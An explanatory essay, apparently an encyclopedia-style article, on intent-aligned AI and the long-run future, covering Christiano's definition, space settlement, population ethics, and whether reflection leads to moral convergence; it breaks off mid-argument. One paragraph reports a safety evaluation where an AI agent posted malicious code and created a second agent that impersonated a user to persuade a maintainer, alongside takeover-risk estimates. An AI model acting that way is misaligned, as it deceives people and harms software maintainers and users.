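# How humans would use intent-aligned AI and what long-run future that would produce

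## What intent alignment settles and what it leaves to people

An AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants, whether the operator is a person, a company or a government. Much of the research on AI safety is about how to build such systems, since an AI more capable than people and at odds with them could end up in charge of them. A smaller body of work covers what people would use AI for if the builders succeed and people stay in charge, and what sort of world that would produce in the long run. These questions belong to ethics, economics and politics at least as much as to computer science, and nobody has settled them.

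### The definition

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, set out the definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). An AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who is working as hard as possible for H. Such an assistant can still misread an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or not know H well enough to realise that H would mind it. The assistant might even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. These mistakes don't make the assistant any less aligned, because alignment depends only on motive. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job, but not more aligned.

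An aligned AI can also make moral errors. It may be quite wrong about what is good, and correcting those errors is part of the alignment problem only to the extent that doing so helps the AI try to do what H wants.

Christiano means "trying to do what H wants" in the sense philosophers call *de dicto*. Suppose A believes that H likes apples and goes to the shop for some, when H in fact prefers oranges. A is still trying to do what H wants in this sense, because A wants to do whatever H wants and apples were its best guess. On the *de re* reading, A is not trying to do what H wants, because the particular thing H wants is oranges and A is not trying to get any. An aligned A would also try to do what H wants when deciding whether to ask about something it is unsure of. It would weigh how much the choice matters to H, how confident A is and how annoying a question would be, though it could misjudge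 that as well.

This distinction matters little for fruit, but it matters a good deal over long periods. An AI with oranges as its goal would keep fetching them after H had lost the taste for them, while one that aims at whatever H wants would switch to pears when H did. So intent alignment does not by itself freeze anyone's present values. If operators come to want better or worse things, their AI will work for those things instead.

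Christiano acknowledged that both "trying" and "what H wants" are imprecise in this definition. We can't simply infer what an AI is trying to do from the objective its training rewarded. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet people don't try to maximise their number of descendants. Christiano considered "what H wants" more problematic. A person may want one thing on impulse, another after a night's sleep, and another after years of discussion with a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. The long-run future could differ greatly depending on which of these wants the AI serves.

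Christiano first wrote of "the AI control problem", following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and reserved "alignment" for the task of building AI that shares human values. Christiano later switched to "alignment" because some people disliked the word "control". The terms also differ slightly in meaning, since control covers any way of coping with an AI whose preferences differ from its operator's, such as shutting it in a very secure box, while alignment means avoiding that difference. By 2021, in an interview on Filan's AI safety research podcast, Christiano was using the more specific name "intent alignment".

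Nobody has yet achieved intent alignment for very powerful AI. In November 2026 Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). The worry is that training rewards a model for getting a high score, which is different from wanting to help. Christiano's example was a safety evaluation in which an agent running on Claude, Anthropic's AI, posted malicious code on a public software site, then created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to persuade the code's human maintainer to accept it. In an interview that month (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026), he judged that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Any account of the future under intent-aligned AI therefore assumes that alignment succeeds, which it may not.

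### One AI, two operators

A value-aligned AI pursues good values of its own, whatever its operator asks, so it can behave very differently from an intent-aligned AI.

A health minister asks an AI to find every patient who has stopped taking tuberculosis medicine, so that nurses can visit them. In another country, a security chief asks the same AI to find everyone who has spoken to a banned newspaper, so that the police can arrest them. In each case the AI matches pharmacy or phone records to addresses and works out who has moved. It checks with the minister whether to include patients who have asked for no further contact, and with the chief whether to include relatives. By Christiano's definition it is equally aligned in both cases, but a value-aligned AI with decent values would help the minister and refuse the security chief.

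Value alignment would be plainly better if the builders could be sure of getting the values right. But a value-aligned AI with a subtle moral error might also refuse the health minister, who might then have no way to overrule it. An operator can at least tell an intent-aligned AI that it has misunderstood. Developers seem to lean towards obedience in practice. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* describes following instructions, a close relative of intent alignment, as the main target at present. But *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk* argues that solving intent alignment first could raise the risk of an existential catastrophe, and that AI should answer to values that a society chooses democratically.

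How obedient AI should be is a separate debate. If AI turns out to be intent-aligned, that guarantees very little about what people will do with it. The minister and the chief have the same AI, and their countries differ because of how each of them uses it.

### The two-step story

Many people who expect aligned AI to go well don't worry much about how people will use it. They think people will first use it to find out what they should use it for, and then use it for that, so no one needs to know in advance what a good future looks like.

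Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment, wrote down this "common story" in 2024 in order to question it. *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place, opens with the story. Neyman wrote that people in the field, Neyman included, had not thought enough about whether a world with aligned AI would be better by their own values than one with unaligned AI. Neyman asked how much a good outcome depends on the two steps happening, and how likely they are. Other questions were whether the optimism assumes that whoever controls the AI would, on ideal reflection, share the optimist's values, and whether such a world would care about the welfare of the AIs themselves. The post's agreement score was negative at first, at about −15 when Neyman asked what exactly people disagreed with.

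One commenter in the thread was fairly optimistic and gave some rough probabilities. The commenter thought that it is natural for people to reflect and grow wiser, and that those who never do probably have little interest in spending the resources of other galaxies. The very rich already give a fair part of their money to altruistic causes. They spend much of the rest on positional goods, which people value because they outrank what others have, and these need not use up much of the universe. On this view, reflective people would end up directing most of the distant resources more or less by default, because nobody else would want them much.

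That is a real argument, but it rests on guesses about human behaviour. The story itself also makes a strong claim, that people can use AI to find out what to do and that they will. Whether they can depends partly on how good AI gets at moral questions, but they also have to choose to use it this way. An intent-aligned AI gives moral advice to an operator who wants it, and the security chief may not. Even an operator who asks may dislike the answer and carry on as before.

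Christiano did not expect alignment to settle everything either. In the 2021 interview with Filan, he guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, and called that a minority of the total amount by which humanity could fall short of its potential. Of the other dangers, he was most frightened that people would go wrong in working out what they want. Humanity will become some kind of civilisation and be content with the result, so no one will be left to notice a wrong turn. These guesses are five years old, and Christiano has since grown much more alarmed about AI takeover, but the point about wrong turns does not depend on the percentages.

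Whether the two-step story holds up comes down to six questions:

1. Who are the operators? The "we" in the story could be everyone alive, a few governments, the owners of one company or a single ruler. A company is an awkward case, since an AI that serves the wishes of the people in it might act quite differently from one that serves its profits.
2. What do they want to start with?
3. Does reflection change what they want? Reflection here means examining and revising one's own values with the help of AI. It matters too whether people who start far apart would end up close together.
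4. Does competition override what they want? A government might like to spend ten years thinking before it does anything drastic, and still feel unable to if a rival is not going to wait.
5. Do their choices last? Some could lead to lock-in, a state in which some feature of society, such as who rules or by what values, becomes very hard to change. Others might fade within a generation.
6. How good is the result? People could be rich, healthy and at peace in a future that still misses most of the value it could have had. A future that achieves most of that value is a mostly-great future, and it is a much higher bar than a pleasant one.

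The answers interact. Wise operators achieve little if competition leaves them few options, and whether it is good for choices to last depends on who made them.

### The resources of other galaxies

The last two questions matter more because the future may extend beyond Earth. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, says in *How to Make the Future Better* that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. Even within the solar system, the available energy is about a billion times what Earth receives from sunlight.

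Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated how far people could in principle reach. In the standard model of cosmology, the expansion of space is speeding up, so a signal sent from Earth today, even at the speed of light, will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Ord calls everything within that distance the affectable universe. Its radius is 16.5 billion light years, on a scale that factors out the expansion, compared with 46.4 billion for the observable universe. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so only about 4.5% of the galaxies in the observable universe are still within reach. This is about 20 billion galaxies, or more than two for every person now alive.

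Setting out might take relatively few resources. Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), concluded that launching the settlement of the whole reachable universe would be a relatively simple task for a civilisation that had already spread between stars. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), estimates that sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond, would probably take just minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. Each craft would carry an AI and tiny robots to build up an industry on arrival. These calculations are about machines that no one has built, and the craft would have to survive millions of years between galaxies and then slow down when they reached their destination.

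There is also no physical reason to hurry. The affectable universe shrinks by about one part in five billion a year, or roughly three galaxies, so it would take 50 million years to lose 1% of it. Ord points out that a year's wait is therefore worthwhile if it improves what people do with each galaxy by as little as one part in five billion. This helps the two-step story, because humanity could deliberate for as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, around 300,000 years, and lose less than 0.01% of what it could have reached.

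All these figures assume that the expansion keeps accelerating, which is not certain. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) fits recent astronomical data with a simple model in which the dark energy behind the acceleration has lately been weakening. Within that model, there is a 93.8% probability that the expansion eventually reverses and the universe collapses. The percentage depends on the model and the choice of data, but if something like it is right, Ord's calculations will need to be redone.

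In the Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that if a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets it first can keep it indefinitely, so the first allocation of star systems decides nearly everything afterwards. Under a rule of finders keepers, the stars go to whichever groups are most powerful when settlement begins. An auction would give them to whoever is richest at the time. A more principled scheme could still turn out badly if the principle was mistaken. Owners might later trade or give away some of their holdings, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first.

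Distance adds to the problem. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers an aggressor that conquers an occupied galaxy. Its neighbours might need millions of years to find out and prepare a response, and each would prefer to leave that response to someone else. Since punishment after the fact is hopeless, the rules have to travel with the first probes, for instance as an AI on board each one that stops the new colony from seizing what belongs to others. Such an AI could hardly ask its operators what they want, because at a distance of ten million light years a question and its answer would take at least twenty million years. It would have to rely on whatever the operators wanted at launch, or on whatever procedure for changing their minds they had thought to include.

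The assumption about defence is probably the weakest part of this argument. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found a way past them. MacAskill replies that a civilisation that has invented everything there is to invent will face no such surprises, which is plausible but impossible to test. Values might also drift over such long periods until the settlers no longer cared about the founders' aims, a possibility Ord takes seriously.

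Ord argues for patience from the standpoint of humanity as a whole, as if one careful planner were deciding. A year's delay would lose humanity three galaxies out of 20 billion, but if whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, a group that waits could lose nearly everything to a rival that launches in the meantime. Forethought suggests holding back widespread settlement and restricting attempts to grab resources in space, to keep options open. That would require agreement among the parties who stand to gain most by going first.

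## Ethical theory: how much value a prosperous future could miss

Who gets the galaxies matters more if some uses of them are much better than others. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that being rich and peaceful is probably not enough for a civilisation to come close to the best possible. If it were enough, people could use intent-aligned AI more or less as they liked and lose little value.

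They measure a future's value on a scale where extinction is zero and the best feasible future is 100%. The best feasible future is the one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A "eutopia" has at least 90% of that future's value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%.

Gambles define these percentages. If someone thinks a future is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction, that future has a value of 0.3 for them. So calling a pleasant future less than mostly great is a strong claim. It means that a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than getting the pleasant future for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitive, and add that taking such a gamble could still be wrong, for instance because it imposes an enormous risk on other people.

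### A pleasant future with a flaw in it

Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Anyone who mainly wants people to be able to live as they choose would call this at least mostly great.

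History is one reason for doubt. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, cruel punishment and the subjugation of women, and often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the present is a moral catastrophe too. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery each year, which may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. People who don't count animals tend to see a different catastrophe. Opponents of abortion point to the more than 70 million abortions a year, and cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases.

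These views can't all be right, and fixing one catastrophe might make another worse, so the list doesn't prove that the present is catastrophic. Still, the list makes it hard to believe that wealth alone removes serious moral flaws.

Moorhouse and MacAskill list over a dozen mistakes that a rich and contented society could make. It might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries ban recreational drugs. It might tolerate some suffering out of respect for autonomy, while greatly underestimating how much suffering matters. It might care less about later years than earlier ones. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a benefit five centuries away counts for about one 20,000th as much as the same benefit now. The first generation able to fix its values permanently might do so before thinking them through. Some possible mistakes are stranger, such as failing to strike deals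 with any beings who are simulating our universe.

Another mistake concerns what makes a life go well. Hedonists think it is having good experiences, some think it is getting what one wants, and others have a longer list that includes knowledge and friendship. The disagreement rarely matters today, because health, money and education help on all three views. It would matter much more if people could design new kinds of mind. Hedonists would think a being in permanent bliss, with no friends, knowledge or freedom, had a superb life, while people with the longer list would think its life was nearly worthless. A universe full of such beings could be close to ideal or have almost no value, depending on which view is right, even though all of them would be happy.

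### Minds designed to serve

Digital minds could greatly outnumber biological ones, so how they are treated might determine most of the future's value. Suppose there are a thousand digital minds for every human, and each being could have a life worth 100. If the humans get lives worth 100 but the digital minds get lives worth 10, the total value is only about 10% of what it could have been, even if nobody suffers.

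People now own AI systems and can run, alter or delete them as they like. If this continues and digital minds have interests, the harm could go beyond mediocre lives. Stopping a digital mind or rewriting much of it might amount to killing it, and the inequality between humans and digital minds might be unjust in itself.

An AI worker designed to enjoy serving is a harder case. It wants to do its job, has no other ambitions, and is happy. A hedonist would find little to object to, and the worker gets everything it wants. But Moorhouse and MacAskill raise the possibility that owning a being with moral status is wrong however much the being likes its work, citing the philosopher Adam Bales's *Against willing servitude* (2025). Most people would presumably be horrified by a plan to breed humans who longed to be servants. Yet if the AI worker is never created, it has no life at all, so it isn't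 obvious who would benefit from the decision not to create it.

This case is directly relevant to intent alignment, because an AI that wants whatever its operator wants is a willing servant by design. Nobody knows whether such systems will have experiences that matter morally, but if they do, a perfect solution to the alignment problem could be part of the moral error.

Giving digital minds full rights is also risky. They could multiply much faster than humans, so with one vote each they would soon hold a large majority. Anyone who thinks human values are especially important might see that as the loss of nearly all value. It could also be difficult to inquire honestly into whether AIs are more than tools, since their owners gain from believing they are not and might train their AI advisers to agree.

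### How many beings, and with what lives

Even a society that treated every being well would have to decide how many there should be. Suppose the same resources can support either a million lives with a wellbeing of 100 or a billion lives with a wellbeing of 1. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the small population has a value of 100 million and the large one a billion, so choosing the small one would lose 90% of the value. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds a certain level, and a life below that level subtracts value. If the level is 5, the small population has a value of 95 million and the large one minus 4 billion.

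The length of lives matters too. Many digital minds might run for a single task and then stop. On a critical-level view, a future of happy but very brief lives could be worse than a future with no lives at all.

Philosophers have not found a theory of population ethics that avoids every uncomfortable conclusion. The total view implies what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, some far larger population with lives barely worth living is better. Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that no theory can meet all of a set of plausible-looking conditions. Superintelligent advisers couldn't make those conditions consistent, though they might help people decide which to give up.

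### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a simple model to explain how one flaw could do so much damage. They treat the value of the future as a product of factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety, each scored between 0 and 1. Five factors at 0.5 multiply to about 0.03. One low score can also make the product small when the others are high. In their example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but multiply to 0.02. Similarly, someone with good health, money and friends but severe depression may have a life closer to the average than to the best.

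The full version of the model draws five factors independently, each equally likely to take any score from 0 to 1. The average future again scores 0.03. Three quarters of futures score below 0.034, and only one in a thousand scores above 0.48. The average is therefore 3% of a perfect score, which practically no future reaches, and 6% or 7% of the one-in-a-thousand score.

These conclusions depend on multiplying the scores. Averaging five scores of 0.5 would give 0.5, the threshold for a mostly great future. Multiplication seems right for some pairs of factors, since a vast population has little value if its members' lives are empty. It seems less suitable for others, since a happy and free society with somewhat too little variety has surely not lost nearly everything.

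The factors may also be correlated. A civilisation wise enough to treat digital minds well is probably more likely to get population ethics right. If all five scores always rise and fall together, each still averages 0.5, but the average product increases from 0.03 to 0.17. About 13% of futures then score above one half, compared with fewer than one in a thousand when the factors are independent. Value might also level off within each factor. If a half-score already secured 90% of a factor's value, five half-scores would give 0.59.

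A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, objected that if value is that fragile, a future that corrects one mistake will still make many others, so there is more to gain in worlds where wealth, bargaining and better thinking systematically lead people to get things right. MacAskill replied that this holds with 100 factors but might not with five. Nobody has shown that there are five, or that they are independent. The model shows how a large loss can occur despite a high average, but its 3% figure is not an estimate.

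### Which moral views make the target narrow

Moorhouse and MacAskill have a second argument that doesn't depend on the product model. They call a moral view "fussy" if, by its standards, a mostly-great future would be very unlikely, say under 1%, without anyone trying hard to bring about the best. On an "easygoing" view, a wide range of futures would count as mostly great.

Views on which value grows without limit, in proportion to resources, are fussy. On these views, an ideal society that filled only one of the 20 billion reachable galaxies would achieve one 20-billionth of the feasible value. If the best use of matter yields a hundred times as much value as a typical pleasant use, a society that settled every reachable galaxy but put all the matter to typical pleasant uses would achieve only 1%.

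Moorhouse and MacAskill expect gaps of this sort because in wealth, city size and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes, a few cases are far above the rest. They also cite a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak support, because remembered intensity isn't the same as value, and a factor of two is far smaller than a factor of a hundred. A more persuasive argument is that human brains are all rather alike, so the best human experiences are weak evidence of how good experience could get.

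Views on which value has no upper limit also have awkward implications. On these views, a one-in-100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia in one solar system. This is one reason to think value has an upper limit.

In practice, a view that limits the value of the whole universe is about as fussy as one with no limit. Suppose the limit is 100, alien civilisations already supply 60, and humanity can add at most 0.001. Even if each extra resource adds less value as the total nears the limit, value rises almost in proportion to resources over so small a range, so half of humanity's resources would add about half of the 0.001.

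A view can be easygoing only if it limits the value of the difference humanity makes, and the limit is low enough to approach. How the view handles bad things also matters. For example, a view might score a future as x/(x + 1), where x is the number of stars with a common-sense utopia around them. One star scores 0.5, nine score 0.9, and no number of stars can score more than 1. If there are 99 such stars and one that is as bad as each of them is good, summing goods and bads before applying the formula gives 98/99, or about 0.99. Scoring them separately and then subtracting gives 0.99 minus 0.5, or 0.49.

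The difference becomes extreme across all ten billion trillion reachable stars. The table is based on the assumption that nobody could use a star better than a common-sense utopia would, which favors the unlimited view.

| View | One good star, nothing else | All stars good except one bad | Nine in ten good, one in ten bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Almost 0 | Almost 1 | 0.8 |
| Limit, goods and bads summed together | 0.5 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
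| Limit, goods and bads scored separately | 0.5 | Just under 0.5 | About 0 |

With separate scoring, one bad star is enough to stop the entire universe from being mostly great. Raising the limit would make that star matter less, but then one good star would no longer be nearly enough, and the view would become more like an unlimited one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find only one easygoing option, summing goods and bads together, and they think it has serious faults. A million galaxies of horror and a million of equal happiness cancel to 0, and adding one more happy star raises the total value to 0.5. If there is also no limit on how bad a future can be, a small chance of a terrible future outweighs a large chance of an excellent one, and extinction can look attractive.

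Moorhouse and MacAskill reject one way of handling uncertainty about which view is right, which is to average the views' scores as if every view had the same amount at stake between extinction and the best feasible future. In their example, one unlimited view and two limited views each get a third of the weight. Common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the unlimited view and 0.8 on each of the others, so its average is 0.53, which counts as mostly great. Their objection is that around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery should have cut the unlimited view's influence to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd. The methods they find more plausible give unlimited views more influence. They call comparisons of stakes between views "very thorny", but the choice of method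 matters here, because common-sense utopia still comes out as mostly great if the stakes are equal.

### Why a mostly happy future can count as bad

Suffering may deserve more weight than happiness. MacAskill's draft estimate is four to ten times as much. Suppose one being in twenty suffers as intensely as the others flourish. The future then scores 0.45 (0.95 minus 0.5) if suffering has a weight of ten, but −4.05 (0.95 minus 5) if it has a weight of 100, which is far worse than extinction.

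Some philosophers reject the trade altogether. Simon Knutsson thinks it is immoral to make happy people happier at the cost of someone else's suffering, and that a theory should not favour doing so. Most of Arrhenius's theorems assume that a satisfactory theory must allow such trades, so Knutsson doesn't consider those theorems a problem for a view like his.

If happiness can't make up for suffering, then suffering counts against a future no matter how many people in it are happy. If one person in a million is in agony, a population of a hundred billion includes 100,000 such people, and settling more stars would add more. This reasoning leads to the concern about astronomical suffering and the idea that it might be best to leave other galaxies empty. The strictest version of the view implies that an empty universe is better than one in which a hundred billion happy people live alongside a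 single person in lasting pain, which few people will accept.

### The Saturation View

In April 2026 MacAskill published a draft of *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026), which presents a new view with an upper limit that he developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. The paper begins with a problem for nearly every existing theory of population ethics, which is that they imply the ideal future consists of endless copies of whatever life yields the most value per unit of resources. MacAskill thinks a world of varied, excellent lives would be better.

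The Saturation View places every possible kind of experience on a landscape, with similar kinds close together. A good experience adds value at its own spot and in the area just around it, and each further copy adds less. MacAskill illustrates this with a grid of nine cells, each scored by the same x/(x + 1) formula. Endless copies of one kind of experience can add value to at most six cells, so their total score stays below 6, while a varied population can approach 9. Bad experiences get a separate score, which is also limited by default.

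This changes the earlier argument, but the target is still narrow. A universe filled with copies of the single best life, which is ideal on many unlimited views, now counts as a failure. A common-sense utopia probably does badly too, since MacAskill guesses that coming close to the limit would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. But bad outcomes around one star no longer ruin the whole future, even when goods and bads are scored separately, because suffering of one kind affects only a small part of the range of possible experiences.

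That tolerance leads to what MacAskill regards as the strongest objection, which is that once a certain kind of torture has happened often enough, more of it hardly counts. Tobias Häberli, commenting on MacAskill's forum post about the view, pointed out that torture is no less bad for the victim because others have suffered in the same way. Another commenter, Paolo Lammens, doubted that variety has value of its own. If the identical lives are as good as the example stipulates, their value already reflects any harm from sameness, and a bonus for variety counts it twice. MacAskill replies that most people would rather live through many wonders than relive the best one forever, even if they were guaranteed not to get bored. Lammens doesn't think anyone can truly imagine reliving it without boredom.

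### The case for an easier target

Most people would probably choose a guaranteed common-sense utopia, without hesitation, over a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Such gambles define a future's value as a percentage of the best one, so this preference is direct evidence that people value the utopia at more than 10% of the best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill share the intuition but overrule it on theoretical grounds. Yet every theory they examine has consequences that look wrong, so trusting the intuition and concluding that the theories need more work is about as reasonable as overruling it.

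There are also reasons to distrust the intuition. Nobody can picture 20 billion galaxies, and people may recoil from gambling with extinction however good the possible outcome is. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare utopia to the things people expect to complete their lives, which tend to leave people wanting something else once they get them.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse described easygoing views as "not totally doomed". Someone who mainly wants their own corner of the universe to go well, and the rest to be free of horrors, might get a great future fairly easily. Moorhouse also warned against picturing a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value as bleak, since its joy and freedom would be real and could far exceed everything humanity has enjoyed so far. A reader in the same thread suggested that people should work on steadily improving society and worry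 less about reaching a narrow target that they will probably miss.

A narrow target can still be likely if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them. The analogy is limited because engineers could agree on what counted as flying, and people may not agree on what counts as a good future.

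## Arguments about reflection: whether people with superintelligent advisers would agree on what is good

Engineers soon learned from crashes which aircraft designs to drop, but ethics has no similar test. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) report that a surprising number of the people they talk to think superintelligent advisers could make up for this. Some of these people think that even a world with a single ruler would have a good chance of a near-best future, because the ruler would find out what is good and then want to do it.

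People often disagree about morality because they disagree about something else. Two people may disagree about euthanasia only because they expect a change in the law to have different consequences. Other disagreements come from reasoning errors that people would admit if someone pointed them out. The argument for agreement is that AI should be good at correcting both kinds of mistake, and if nothing else divides people, their moral views should end up much the same.

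Ethics may also be too hard for human brains. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all. With enough computing power, each person could run billions of simulations of their own reflection, each covering millions of years of thought. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought's Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this and expect AI to become better at ethical reasoning than any human. But they think most people with power are unlikely to reach the correct view and act on it.

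People would act on advice about what is good only if they wanted whatever is good, in the same open-ended way that Christiano's aligned AI wants whatever its operator wants. Such advice won't change the life of someone who is devoted to helping the poor and would carry on even after learning that something else was better.

### Why present agreement may not last

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these help with almost any aim. As with the rival theories of wellbeing, this agreement could break down once technology lets people pursue exactly what they ultimately want.

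Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that the church should give up polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People rich and secure enough not to need their neighbours' goodwill would have less reason to conform.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot will still be close together after 10 metres, whichever way they walk, but after 100 miles a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. In a simple mathematical version, each person's view drifts at random, independently of everyone else's. The expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart.

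But the random walk assumes that nothing draws views back together, which is the point in dispute. Even a weak pull towards a common view would eventually stop the gap from growing. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect divergence because people will be able to change themselves. Some may stay human while others upload their minds to computers and rewrite them, and they may rely on advisers with different training and personalities.

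Disagreement could also emerge quite late. Two groups might both want to cure the easy diseases first and then end extreme poverty, and go on agreeing for centuries before they reach a choice where one group's ideal future rules out the other's. If the target is narrow, either group could lose most of what it hoped for because of that one disagreement.

### People who don't want the advice

Politicians mostly choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice but rarely whether it is mistaken. People could use AI in the same way, by telling it to reflect on ethics but only to reach conclusions that fit their religion or put biological humans first. An intent-aligned AI would presumably comply.

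Others may not want to act on any kind of ethical reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone buying a birthday present for their partner who strongly suspects that, after countless years of earnest thought, they could no longer justify favouring their partner over anyone else and would spend the money differently. It's hard to imagine many people cancelling the present for that reason. Their reflective self could try to explain its reasons, but that might be like explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would find the idea of such reflection confusing, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or see their reflective self as an unwelcome alien.

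Agreement about ethics among all the world's AI advisers would make no difference to someone who mainly wants what is best for themselves.

OscarD, a commenter on the MacAskill and Moorhouse summary, suggested a slower route that doesn't need everyone to be interested in finding what is right. Most people go along with whatever ethics polite society requires, but a few actively look for what is right and gradually influence the rest over many generations. Moorhouse replied that this works if the better views are also more persuasive, which they may not be. OscarD thought that these few people would still push society somewhat towards the truth even if truth and persuasiveness were unrelated. This could fail if the truth were so convoluted that simpler errors spread more easily.

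If lock-in comes early, people may also not have generations in which to change their moral views. Much past moral progress came from wronged people demanding better treatment. Chickens can't do that, and neither could digital minds trained never to complain.

### If there is a moral truth, and if there isn't

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument comes from metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and antirealists deny this. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people are unlikely to converge on the same moral views, whichever side is right.

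If there is a moral truth, superintelligent advisers might well find it, and people's beliefs would then converge. But the truth could be very different from what people care about now. Dale and Saad discuss one reason to expect this in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection shaped at least some human values in a way that gives us reason to distrust them, so people should revise their values drastically. A parent might not welcome an AI's advice to give up special concern for their own children, for example.

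Philosophers disagree about whether believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it does, people may prefer not to find out the moral truth, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. If it doesn't, everyone could accept the truth and carry on as before, just as many people believe they ought to give more to charity and don't.

If there is no moral truth, the problem of motivation shrinks, because what is good relative to a person depends on what that person wants, or would want after ideal reflection. But there is also no independent answer for different people to converge on. They might still converge if they all reflected in the correct way, but someone who doubts that there are correct values will probably also doubt that there is a correct way to reflect.

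People who accept the same moral theory may still disagree greatly about what to create. Suppose that after long reflection, Ana and Ben are both classical utilitarians, who think that only pleasure and suffering matter. Both want to use the galaxies to produce as much pleasure, minus suffering, as possible. They must agree on what pleasure is and learn which sizes and types of brain or computer produce it most efficiently. Even if they agree that any computer running the right program would feel pleasure, and AI solves the engineering, they still have to decide which experience to produce. The options include a vast range of experiences that no human has ever had. Ana chooses something like perfect serenity and Ben something closer to hilarity.

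If there is no fact about which experience is better, measurements and arguments may never lead Ana and Ben to agree. Suppose each thinks the other's choice is worth a hundredth as much as their own. Ben would then think that a universe Ana designed had only 1% of the value it could have had, even though the two agree on every general question in ethics.

Other moral theories leave more of these choices open, such as whether beauty or wild nature has value of its own, and exactly how fast a good loses value as it becomes plentiful. People also have to choose how to reflect. They may differ in whether they trust strong intuitions over a simple theory, and in how far from their starting values they are willing to end up. Moorhouse and MacAskill think shared human preferences are much too weak to settle all this. They compare reaching agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an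 astronomical haystack.

However, the argument depends heavily on the target being narrow. If Ben thought Ana's universe was 90% as good as his own, their disagreement would hardly matter. The realist half of the argument is also less secure than the antirealist half, because the moral truth could be alien to us and nobody knows how likely that is.

### Other humans and the paperclip maximiser

Many people take a middle position, that humans would converge with one another on reflection but aliens and AIs would not converge with humans. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this less plausible than either broad convergence or almost none. For all humans to converge on such a narrow set of views, something about the world would probably have to lead them to it. For instance, having a good experience might lead anyone to believe that it is good, but this could happen to other kinds of mind too.

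In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why anyone who fears an AI's values should trust other people's. He questions an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about unaligned AI. Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile, meaning that if an AI with slightly wrong goals had the power to rearrange the universe, the result would be almost worthless.

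The reasoning is that two goals can favor the same actions in ordinary cases and different actions in extreme ones. Carlsmith uses a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander. In the San Francisco Bay Area, you can take any train line between Balboa Park and West Oakland, because they all follow the same route. After West Oakland, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

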